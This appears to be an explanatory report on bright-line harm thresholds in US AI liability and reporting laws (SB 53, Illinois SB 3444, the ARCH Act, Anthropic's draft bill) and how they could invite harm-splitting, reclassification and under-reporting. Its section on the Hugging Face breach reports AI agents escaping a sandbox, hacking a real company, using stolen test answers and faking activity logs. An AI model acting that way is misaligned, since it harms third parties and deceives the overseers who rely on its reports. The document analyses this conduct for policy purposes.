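# How Bright-Line Harm Thresholds in AI Liability Law Could Distort Developer and Attacker Behavior

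## What a harm threshold is and how bunching is measured

A harm threshold is a fixed number of casualties or dollars at which a legal duty, liability or immunity begins. Several recent AI laws and bills contain one, often set at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, as in California's SB 53. These rules mostly concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Economists have long studied how people behave near fixed cutoffs in tax and regulation. They often find bunching, which is an excess of cases just on the favorable side of the cutoff compared with a smooth distribution.

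A tax return usually has one author, but several parties may influence the count of harm from an AI system. The developer logs the incident, the victims decide what to claim, and a court or agency may settle the final figure. If someone used the system to do damage on purpose, that attacker also influenced the count. When the law changes sharply at 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, these parties do not all want the count on the same side of the threshold.

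### Liability, shields and reporting duties

The default rule in American accident law is negligence, which requires the injured person to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. According to a Lawfare article, a company owes this care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. A frontier developer that carelessly builds, stores or releases a system can therefore already owe damages for physical harm.

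Under strict liability, an injured person does not have to prove fault. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of a neighbor's pet tiger and flying rubble from dynamite, where the owner or blaster pays for the harm even after taking reasonable precautions. In practice, strict liability and negligence are not clearly separate. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how American products liability, though strict in name, has moved back toward negligence for faulty designs and warnings. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that no US state has enacted strict liability for AI products, while the European Union will apply it to AI products released from December 9, 2026.

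A liability shield protects a defendant from liability when stated conditions hold, such as the defendant having published a safety plan. A reporting duty requires a company to tell a public authority about an event, usually by a deadline. Reporting doesn't compensate victims, but it can lead to an investigation and give future plaintiffs evidence, so a company may care about the duty much more than the fine for violating it would suggest.

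Under these rules, a harm threshold can trigger a report, liability, or, if a shield covers only harm above the line, immunity. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) restates a proposal of the liability kind, which would impose strict but limited liability on developers for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. Any such rule needs a threshold for what counts as catastrophic. A developer facing liability at $1 billion would prefer a recorded loss of $990 million, but immunity reverses the incentives, so a developer whose shield starts at $1 billion would prefer $1.01 billion and the claimants would want the lower figure.

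### Notches and kinks

Economists distinguish two kinds of cutoff, kinks and notches. At a kink, only the rate on further units changes, so the total owed does not jump. At a notch, the total owed jumps or the whole legal treatment changes. Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, describes a kink as a break in slope and a notch as a break in level.

Suppose a developer owes 10% of the harm it causes, as long as the harm is no more than $1 billion. With a kink, it owes 30% of each dollar of harm beyond that. With a notch, it owes 30% of all the harm, including the first $1 billion, once the total passes the threshold.

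| Harm | Owed with a kink | Owed with a notch |
|---|---|---|
| $900 million | $90 million | $90 million |
| $1,000 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| $1,001 million | $100.3 million | $300.3 million |
| $1,100 million | $130 million | $330 million |

The first million dollars of harm past the line costs the developer $300,000 under the kink and $200.3 million under the notch.

Real tax schedules have notches too. Slemrod (2013), in *Buenas notches*, a survey of cutoffs in tax systems, cites the 2010 property tax in one zone of Jerusalem. The rate was 40.68 shekels per square meter for apartments of up to 120 square meters and 54.70 on every meter for larger ones, so the tax jumped by about 1,682 shekels at the line. Under the US Saver's Credit, a married couple reporting $30,001 of income instead of $30,000 could lose $600. That couple is in the dominated range, the stretch just past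 a notch where a person is worse off than at the notch. A kink has no such range. Accident law also has notches. In many states, a plaintiff who bears more than half the fault recovers nothing. The Stanford law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom, in The Wall Street Journal's *Comparative-Negligence Laws & Car-Accident Claims* (2026), calls this a "knife-edge problem", since a plaintiff with 50.1% of the fault gets nothing while one with 49.9% may recover a substantial sum.

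Slemrod also distinguishes quantity notches, which depend on how much of something there is, from characteristic notches, which depend on what kind of thing it is. A harm threshold usually combines the two, because it sets an amount and defines which harm counts toward it. Some notches are unavoidable because the treatment cannot be applied partially. This is largely true of a reporting duty, since a company either files or does not, whereas damages could rise gradually.

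### How economists measure bunching

A hypothetical register of AI incidents groups losses into $10 million bins, with a notch at the $1 billion threshold. A researcher plots the number of incidents in each bin, excludes the bins near the threshold, and fits a smooth curve (usually a polynomial) to the rest. Extending the curve across the excluded bins gives the counterfactual, an estimate of what the register would look like without the threshold.

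Suppose the curve predicts 20 incidents in the last bin below $1 billion, and 19, 18 and 17 in the three bins above. The register shows 47 below, and 9, 8 and 10 above. The excess below and the gap above are both 27, which is consistent with incidents having moved across the line. A gap much larger than the excess would suggest that some incidents had left the register altogether. As Slemrod explains, one standard method for notches assumes rather than tests that the excess equals the gap, and uses that to decide where the affected range ends. This assumption is convenient for tax returns but would be a bad one for AI incidents if the worry is that some of them go unrecorded.

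With a kink there is an excess but no hole to compare it with. Economists turn the excess into an elasticity, a measure of how strongly people respond. Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2021), in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching*, give a common approximation for an income tax:

elasticity ≈ (B ÷ f) ÷ (K × ln[(1 − t₀) ÷ (1 − t₁)])

Here B is the share of taxpayers who bunch, f is the counterfactual share per dollar of income at the cutoff, K is the cutoff, and t₀ and t₁ are the tax rates below and above it. Suppose 2% of taxpayers bunch at $30,000, where the counterfactual share is 2% per $1,000 of income. The bunchers then came from a band about $1,000 wide. If the tax rate rises from 10% to 20% at the cutoff, the elasticity is about 0.28, meaning that keeping 1% more of each extra dollar raises reported income by about 0.28%.

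These estimates depend on the curve, which fills in a distribution that nobody observes inside the band. The same pile could come from very responsive people, or from less responsive people who were numerous there. Bertanha and colleagues show that a kink alone isn't enough to distinguish the two, however large the sample. For married, self-employed Americans facing a kink in a tax credit for low earners, the original method gives an elasticity of 0.77, while one of the paper's methods gives 0.55 and another a lower bound of 0.48. Notches are more informative. If everyone adjusted perfectly, the width of the empty stretch above the line would reveal the response without any assumption about the curve, but real people don't adjust perfectly.

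Harm thresholds raise two further problems. First, one billion is a round number, so loss estimates would probably cluster there with or without a law. Second, catastrophes are rare. *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* (Huang, 2026) shows that with too few bunchers, the usual estimate goes to zero even when people respond. If the sample contains no bunchers, the standard confidence interval shrinks to a single point. When the expected number of bunchers is one, this happens about 37% of the time. These results come from theory and simulation and cover only kinks, but the small-number problem presumably applies to notches too. A register with five AI incidents of about a billion dollars each could not show bunching, and the absence of bunching would be little evidence about whether anyone had moved a figure. Most of the useful evidence therefore has to come from settings with many more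 cases.

### What people change

Bunching can come from a real response or a reporting response. A real response is a change in the underlying conduct, such as producing less or taking more care. A reporting response changes only what someone records or declares. Only a real response makes anyone safer, but both put extra cases under the threshold, so bunching alone does not show which one occurred.

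In *Tax Systems* (2002), the economist Joel Slemrod ranks the responses he saw after the big American tax changes of the 1980s and early 1990s. Timing comes first, then accounting and relabeling, and real conduct such as work and saving comes a distant last. When the top US tax rate on capital gains was about to rise from 20% to 28% in 1987, investors sold far more stock and other assets than usual at the end of 1986. After the top income tax rate fell from 50% to 28%, the reported incomes of the rich rose sharply, mostly because they changed the timing of income or moved it from corporate to personal returns. Slemrod also found that the timing of deaths responded slightly to changes in the estate tax, though he added that this may partly reflect changes in the *reported* date of death.

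The ordering is a regularity in tax data, and Slemrod wrote in 2013 that it still lacked a satisfactory explanation. Part of the large timing effect comes from the notch itself, since missing a deadline by one day can cost as much as a year's difference in rates. He also warned that responses measured under lax enforcement do not carry over to strict enforcement. If the ordering holds for AI incidents, developers would first change when they close their tallies and how they value losses, and would take extra care only later, if at all.

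Harm differs from income in a way that points in the same direction. A taxpayer can choose to earn $29,999. Nobody can choose an accident that injures exactly 50 people. Before the accident, a developer faces a spread of possible outcomes, and the threshold matters only through the chance of crossing it. Suppose crossing costs $200 million, and a safeguard would cut the yearly chance of crossing from 0.3% to 0.2%. The threshold then adds $200,000 a year to the value of the safeguard. That is a real incentive, though a modest one, and it would not produce a pile of accidents at 50. After the accident, the whole $200 million may depend on whether the count is 50 or 51, and by then somebody is counting. (An attacker, who can choose a target in advance, is a partial exception.)

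The people who decide which side of a threshold a case falls on can cause bunching even when they have no money at stake. Best and Donohue (2012), in *Jury Nullification in Modified Comparative Negligence Regimes*, compared 823 jury findings from two groups of states. In one group, a plaintiff more than 50% at fault recovers nothing; in the other, the award is only reduced in proportion to fault. Juries put plaintiffs above 50% in 7.6% of cases where that barred recovery and in 21.9% where it did not. Some of the difference must come from plaintiffs who expected to lose and never sued. But that would also leave fewer cases near 50%, yet 19.5% of findings in the states with the cutoff fell between 40% and 49%, compared with 12.1% in the others.

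Nguyen and colleagues tested the same question in an experiment with 199 mock jurors and cases of AI harm, and found a much smaller effect. After learning of a cutoff, jurors moved a finding across it in 3.9% of records, against 2.3% among jurors told only about rules without a cutoff. One juror cut the victim's share from 50% to 49% and otherwise repeated the earlier reasoning. Part of the difference from the real verdicts may arise because these jurors decided alone and many had started far from the cutoff. The real verdicts also come from states that differ in more than this rule. A share of fault is easier to nudge than a death count because it is a matter of judgment, and an estimate of the damage from an AI incident falls somewhere in between.

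### Splitting, reclassifying and under-reporting harm

Harm-splitting means dividing one body of harm into several events or claims so that each stays under a threshold. For example, an AI agent might corrupt payment records at dozens of banks over three weeks, at a cost of $1.4 billion, and the developer might report two incidents of $700 million, one for each version of the software. An aggregation rule adds related events or claims together before comparing the total with the threshold. Whether splitting works depends on whether the law has such a rule and how it is written. Slemrod relays an anecdote about the Israeli property tax in which buyers purchase two adjoining apartments, each under 120 square meters, and knock down the wall between them.

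Reclassification means placing harm in a legal category that the threshold does not count. Suppose an AI-assisted break-in at a food company ruins $1.2 billion of machinery and stock, and the threshold counts only property damage. If the developer can get $250 million of spoiled stock treated as lost sales, the damage that counts drops to $950 million. Legal categories can also change how products are designed. Slemrod reports that when Indonesia taxed motorcycles more lightly than cars, a new kind of motorcycle appeared, with three wheels and benches for up to eight passengers.

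Under-reporting means leaving harm out of the record, which a developer can do without lying. For example, a medical chatbot might recommend wrong doses that seriously injure 58 people, and its developer might confirm 47 of the injuries and never follow up the other 11 complaints. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the prospect of liability already discourages frontier developers from investigating and disclosing risks, which he finds especially disturbing because society relies on those same companies to discover them. His argument is about liability in general, but a threshold would concentrate the same incentive on the complaint that takes the count from 50 to 51.

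## California's SB 53 and the Hugging Face breach

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires frontier developers to publish information about their models and report certain incidents to the state. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law does not make developers pay for harm, but its definition of "catastrophic risk" includes a harm threshold. New York and Illinois have adopted nearly the same definition, and in October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reused the threshold's figures in a draft federal bill.

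### The definition of catastrophic risk

In the statute, which the legal database CounselStack reproduces, a catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material". It is the risk that, by building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model, a developer will "materially contribute" to harm above either of two figures. One is death or serious injury for more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must also arise from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of these things:

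- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form without a foundation model, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm from a combination of software if the frontier model did not materially contribute to that harm. According to *SB 53*, a September 2025 bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as property damage.

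The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to those in California's law and New York's amended RAISE Act. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats California's figures, "single incident" wording and list of conduct. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027. All three laws use the threshold only to impose duties, while two bills, Illinois SB 3444 and the ARCH Act, would change liability at $1 billion.

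California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it, while Illinois gives it 72 hours after learning enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred. The difference matters for under-reporting. A developer that has confirmed 47 serious injuries and left other complaints unread could argue that it has discovered nothing reportable in California. That argument is weaker in Illinois if the facts the developer already knows point to more than 50 serious injuries.

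### From $500 million to $1 billion

California's first attempt, SB 1047, set its harm threshold at $500 million. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. SB 1047 went much further and would have required developers to take reasonable measures against critical harm, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down.

In a 2024 discussion on the forum LessWrong titled *re Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, one participant considered a developer that has $5 billion and causes $1 billion of damage. Under Anthropic's proposal, the developer would have been liable and could have paid. The participant's view depended partly on how likely it was that several catastrophes causing more than $500 million of damage, but no more than a developer could afford, would come before a much larger one.

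Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic functions. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 set its harm thresholds at $1 billion and more than 100 people. The final text kept the $1 billion threshold but lowered the other to more than 50 people.

On its own, the lower count makes the law cover more events, but lawmakers narrowed the rest of the definition at the same time. The July draft counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025). Lawmakers dropped everything after "incident". The draft also covered models that helped a person carry out a cyberattack, while the final text covers a cyberattack only if it happens without meaningful human oversight or the model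 also evades control. According to the committee's September analysis, lawmakers narrowed the definition in response to the bill's opponents. In the same round of changes, they removed a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

### What a developer could dispute

Deaths are usually easy to count, though their cause may be unclear. Serious injuries are harder to count, and SB 53's list of definitions does not explain the term. Elsewhere the statute refers to "bodily injury" and, in its rule for emergencies, to "serious physical injury", so a lawyer could argue that "serious injury" also includes psychological harm. Suppose a criminal releases an AI agent into a hospital network and leaves it to work alone. Twenty patients die and another 45 are treated late, some with lasting effects. The incident crosses the threshold only if at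 least 31 of the 45 count as seriously injured.

That calculation adds deaths and injuries together, which is the natural reading. But casualties and property damage count separately, so an incident that kills 45 people and destroys $900 million of property is below both thresholds.

Property can be "tangible or intangible", so data and trade secrets presumably count, but the definitions don't include a method for valuing them. If an AI agent copies a drug company's unpublished research, the company still has the research, and its loss depends on what a rival does with the copy, so one expert might estimate the loss at $300 million and another at $2 billion. The July draft referred to damage to "rights in money or property", which may have covered a wider range of purely financial losses than the final wording does.

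Whether harm-splitting works depends on the meaning of "single incident". The definitions contain no rule for adding related harms together, although the July draft's "course of conduct" could have served as one. In the earlier example of corrupted bank records, the AI agent plausibly engaged in one course of conduct. Under the final wording, its developer could count each bank as a separate incident. The state could answer that it was all a single incident because one model pursued one goal throughout.

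The phrase "materially contribute" leaves unclear how much a model must add. If a trained chemist makes a weapon using textbooks, years of experience and some advice from a chatbot, the developer can point to the exclusion for information available elsewhere, and the state can point to the step where the chemist had been stuck. The September analysis uses the idea of marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond earlier technologies such as search engines. Applying that idea after an attack requires guessing what the attacker would have managed without the model.

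Harm of any size falls outside the definition if the model did none of the things it lists. A medical chatbot whose wrong doses seriously injure 58 people would probably not count, because bad medical advice isn't on the list. Similarly, if a criminal approves each stage of a cyberattack that an AI system carries out, the developer can argue that the attack had meaningful human oversight and so falls outside the definition, even though the number of casualties is the same.

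### What a developer must report

SB 53 requires a report for each "critical safety incident". There are four types, and lawmakers changed all of them between the July draft and the final law. (Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model.)

| Type of incident | July 2025 draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to model weights, changes them or takes them | No harm needed | Death or bodily injury |
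| A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm | More than 100 people or $1 billion | More than 50 people or $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a model | Death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | No harm needed | No harm needed, but the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

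In the final law, only deception is reportable without actual harm. The late changes listed in the September analysis include narrowing some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". Lawmakers had amended the text six days before the committee considered it.

The wording of SB 53 leaves some doubt about how much harm must occur before a developer has to report it. The law requires reports of "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". That might cover a weapon that could have killed thousands but injured 12 people. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, take the stricter view that the harm itself must affect more than 50 people or exceed $1 billion. They call this an exceptionally high bar for a basic, low-burden reporting duty.

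On that reading, a developer that loses control of a model must report if even one person suffers a bodily injury, so it gains nothing by keeping the number of casualties at 50. The threshold of 50 matters mainly when a model helps with a weapon or commits a crime without any loss of control. The dollar threshold matters when nobody gets hurt. If a developer lost control of a model and it destroyed $990 million of property without injuring anyone, the incident would not be reportable as a loss of control, and the damage would also fall short of the dollar threshold for a catastrophe.

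The direct burden of reporting is small. According to the statute's reporting section, also on CounselStack, a report contains the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymized, aggregated information, starting in 2027. But state officials can pass a report to the legislature or the federal government, which a developer with billions in revenue might mind more than the paperwork or a $1 million penalty. Members of the public can also report incidents, which makes it harder for a developer to keep an incident from the state.

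The same definition also determines which risks a large developer must cover in its published safety plan, where the figures apply to forecast harm. A developer that expects some kind of misuse to injure at most 40 people can leave it out of the plan. Nobody can check that estimate against a list of victims, so a developer can probably understate a forecast more easily than a report of actual harm.

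### A breach outside the reporting rules

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives SB 53 reports, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Pho (2026) describes the hearing in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, written for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The office later told the site that the law was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident.

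The breach fell far below the figures, though the official's word "threshold" might suggest that it came close. It caused no physical injury, and Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited. Any duty to report therefore depended on deception, the only type of reportable incident that doesn't require harm.

Arnold and Llerena go through the elements of that type and conclude that it is unclear whether the breach meets them. The models had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers, which might be deception or just the use of every available means. The exception for tests arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking ability in a controlled setting and had not planned for an attack on a real company. The hardest element to satisfy was a demonstration of materially increased catastrophic risk. Stronger hacking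 ability raises the potential damage, but so do most improvements in AI, and this breach fell far short of mass injury.

The public broadcaster KQED reads the exception more broadly in *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, reporting that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading fits the statute's wording better, because the statute excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and that behavior is deceiving the developer.

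They were writing in July, when the public did not yet know whether the models had tried to hide their actions. In late August, the AI evaluation group METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. The evidence of deception is now considerably stronger than it was at the time of the hearing, but it doesn't settle whether the breach demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk.

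Under the July 2025 draft, OpenAI would probably have had to report the incident. That version covered deception without also requiring proof of catastrophic risk. It also covered a loss of control that caused financial or property damage, which might have included Hugging Face's costs. So the gap seems to come mostly from the late amendments, and lowering the harm thresholds, say from 50 people to 20, would not have closed it. Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident too.

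The episode shows a gap in coverage. These accounts contain no evidence that OpenAI split the incident, relabeled the harm or lowered a figure to stay under a threshold. It had no need to, because the incident caused no injuries and little damage.

OpenAI also published an account of the breach voluntarily, which is some evidence against concealment. But Hugging Face had announced the attack five days earlier, without naming a culprit. OpenAI then let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate, but limited them to an 18-day period and had them agree not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which had not been public before. Mission Local reports that SB 53 also did not cover that incident or several others in which Anthropic's and Meta's systems gained unauthorized access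 to other organizations.

With so few reportable events, the state will find it hard to tell whether developers are complying, because an almost complete lack of incident reports could result from either perfect compliance or widespread under-reporting. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

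### Proposals to change the law

Arnold and Llerena object that the reporting duty is circular because it depends on whether an incident shows greater risk, which a developer often can't tell until someone has investigated. They would require developers to report model theft and loss of control even without harm, as well as unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards. The narrow categories could remain for more burdensome disclosures. European rules with tiered reporting deadlines take a related approach. Arnold and Llerena also warn that a company has a reason to do fewer or worse risk assessments if the duty to report arises only from an assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments.

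In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, after lobbying against the bill the year before. The company wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity, as well as monitoring of new models during training and evaluation for incidents such as break-ins, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the added costs could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he also thought the protections might be necessary. OpenAI itself told Newsom in 2025 that young companies often cannot absorb compliance costs.

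A company that asks for closer monitoring after its own breach does not appear mainly concerned with keeping such events off the record. But the request, as Quiroz-Gutierrez describes it, concerned monitoring and security. Unless lawmakers also changed the definition of a critical safety incident, a developer could detect a similar breach promptly and still have no clear duty to report it.

By early December 2026, none of the three states appears to have amended its harm figures or its list of reportable incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment, still lists getting the government enough information about serious incidents among the things California needs to do. From 2027, SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large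 frontier developer. The September analysis mentions no such review for "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident", so this procedure may leave the harm threshold unchanged.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to stem from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. The figures match California's, and Anthropic (2026) had recommended in its June policy framework that a federal definition of catastrophic risk follow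 SB 53.

The same figures would have a much larger effect under the draft, where a risk above the threshold could take a product off the market, than in California, where an incident above it leads to a short confidential report. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the Commerce Department would have to argue for a blocking order before a federal judge, and no other agency could suspend a model.

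The court would also be judging harm that an unreleased model might cause, so the two sides would argue over forecasts. A developer about to lose its main product would have good reason to commission a low one. For biological weapons, the exact figure might rarely decide the case, since a plausible forecast could run far beyond 50 deaths, and the parties would probably argue over whether the risk was "imminent". For cyberattacks, a dispute over whether the damage would reach $1 billion seems more likely.

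Critics mostly attacked the procedure. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The court would decide "without deference" to the Commerce Department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, noted that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would also override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, including their incident reporting rules, and would give the Commerce Department no power to set its own standard for a safe model. Hashim concludes that only Congress could then strengthen the rules, so changing the figures would presumably also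 require Congress.

Anthropic defended the draft as a practical first step. A spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said that federal policymakers had wanted to see its framework as a bill, and that the text left out some things Anthropic would like to become law. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and replies that people understand a circulated bill as a request for what it contains.

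There is also a case for a demanding threshold. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that the government should have the power to block dangerous models, under rules that prevent it from overreaching. A fixed, high figure limits that power because officials could not use a minor harm as a pretext for suspending a product. Neely (2026), a governance consultant, adds in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* that a threshold for blocking a model does not imply that smaller harms are acceptable, and that a test a court can enforce is much more useful than voluntary principles. But he warns that when regulated companies write such proposals, they tend to set thresholds they can meet.

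Cimino called the wording of the section on state laws "not precise enough", and Anthropic has promised to rewrite the section. Neither Stanciuc nor Hashim reports a promise to change the figures.

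## Two bills that change liability at $1 billion

California's figures determine what a developer must plan for and report. Two proposals from 2026 would use similar figures to decide whether a developer pays for harm. Illinois SB 3444 would free developers from liability for very large harms if they met certain conditions. The ARCH Act, a model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, would make developers strictly liable for such harms. Neither is law, so nobody has had the chance to respond to them, but both texts are specific enough to work out who would gain if the harm were counted as larger or smaller.

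### Immunity under SB 3444

State senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in the Illinois General Assembly in February 2026. The bill defines "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damage to "rights in property". A frontier model must have caused or materially enabled the harm in one of two ways. Either someone created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acted with "no meaningful human intervention" in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

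A developer would not be liable for critical harm if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The protocol summarizes how the developer tests for critical harm, reduces the risk and secures its unreleased models. The report summarizes the results of those tests when the model is released. Recklessness generally means ignoring a known, serious risk, so this protection would cover ordinary carelessness.

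The publication conditions are fairly light. A developer must follow its protocol only "prior to the release" of the model. The protocol must describe how the developer will monitor for critical harm after release, but a developer that neglects this monitoring apparently keeps its liability shield unless the neglect is reckless. A developer needs neither document if it does not reasonably foresee a material difference between the new model and one it has already evaluated in a similar way. A developer with a similar protocol also qualifies if it agrees to be bound by the European Union's safety requirements, or if it gives a US federal agency access to its models for research and evaluation.

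### Strict liability under the ARCH Act

The ARCH Act is named after the title of Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, which the institute published in July 2026. The act classifies developing, training and releasing frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity, the category in which American courts place blasting. If a frontier model causes catastrophic harm, its developer is liable no matter how careful the developer was. The developer cannot defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own or contrary to its design.

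The two bills share a dollar figure but differ in most other respects:

| | SB 3444 | ARCH Act |
|---|---|---|
| Effect above the threshold | No liability, if the developer qualifies | Strict liability |
| Deaths and injuries | 100 people killed or seriously injured | 100 deaths, or 500 substantial physical injuries or illnesses |
| Property damage | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Critical infrastructure | No separate test | Significant disruption, with no figure |
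| Type of conduct | Weapons, or crimes without meaningful human intervention | Any |
| Period | None stated | Twelve months, with differences between clauses |

SB 3444 counts deaths and serious injuries together, so 60 deaths and 40 serious injuries are enough to meet its casualty threshold. The ARCH Act counts them separately, so a disaster that kills 99 people and injures 499 would fall below both of its casualty thresholds.

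The infrastructure clause could cover some cases where damage falls short of $1 billion. If an AI agent shuts down a regional power grid and causes $600 million in damage, the developer may still be strictly liable, provided a court finds the disruption "significant". Because that term is vague, the outcome is harder to predict, but there is also no set amount of damage for anyone to stay under.

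In earlier recommendations to the US Senate, the Future of Life Institute (2024) proposed basing liability on what a model can do. Developing the most advanced general-purpose systems would carry strict liability. For somewhat less capable ones, courts would presume negligence unless the developer proved otherwise. A dispute over whether 99 or 100 people died would not affect which rule applied, though developers would presumably argue about capability measurements instead.

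### What a developer would expect to pay

Suppose a careless but not reckless developer faces claims over an AI-driven cyberattack. Victims can show that its model caused the damage, but they have only a 30% chance of proving negligence, so the developer's expected payment under ordinary law is 30% of the harm. Assume also that SB 3444 covers this type of attack, that the developer qualifies for the bill's shield, and that the ARCH Act applies to the whole loss once that loss passes $1 billion.

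| Harm | Ordinary law | ARCH Act | SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900 million | $270 million | $270 million | $270 million |
| $990 million | $297 million | $297 million | $297 million |
| $1,010 million | $303 million | $1,010 million | $0 |
| $1,500 million | $450 million | $1,500 million | $0 |

Both bills create a notch, an abrupt change in liability at $1 billion of harm. If the recorded harm rises from $990 million to $1,010 million, the expected payment rises by $713 million under the ARCH Act and falls by $297 million under SB 3444. Under ordinary law, it would rise by $6 million.

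The size of each jump depends on how strong the negligence case is. If victims would win with probability *p*, the developer's expected payment at the line rises by (1 − *p*) × $1 billion under the ARCH Act and falls by *p* × $1 billion under SB 3444. With a 10% chance of proving negligence, the ARCH Act adds $900 million and SB 3444 removes $100 million. With an 80% chance, the ARCH Act adds $200 million and SB 3444 removes $800 million. SB 3444 therefore saves the most money for a developer that was probably negligent. The ARCH Act makes the most difference when victims can't prove what went wrong inside the company, and *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's summary of the bill, gives that problem as a main reason for it.

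The zero in the SB 3444 column is a simplification, because victims could still try to prove recklessness. If they had a 5% chance of succeeding, the expected payment on $1,010 million of harm would be about $50 million. Victims in other states might also sue under their own states' laws, which an Illinois statute might not displace.

### Who would argue for a larger figure

In an ordinary lawsuit, claimants argue that their losses are large and the defendant argues that they are small. Both sides would do the same under the ARCH Act, but with more at stake. If the damage were close to $1 billion, a developer would have good reason to spend tens of millions of dollars on experts who could lower the estimate by 2%.

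SB 3444 would reverse the roles. If 97 people had died or been seriously injured, the developer would argue that three more patients had been hurt badly enough to bring the total to 100, and the victims would dispute it. Defendants usually have to prove that they qualify for an immunity, so the developer would probably have to present evidence that the harm reached the threshold.

The victims' interests would also conflict, because each wants a high value for its own loss and a low value for the total. Suppose a group of hospitals has lost $980 million and a food company then discovers that the same attack cost it $30 million. If the court counts the food company's loss, the total is $1,010 million and every victim's expected payment, including the food company's, drops to zero. Keeping quiet about the loss might not help, because the definition depends on the harm that occurred, not the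 amount victims claim, and the developer could present evidence of the other $30 million. However far the total rises above the threshold, victims expect less than they would just below it, so a group that loses $5 billion still expects less than one that loses $990 million.

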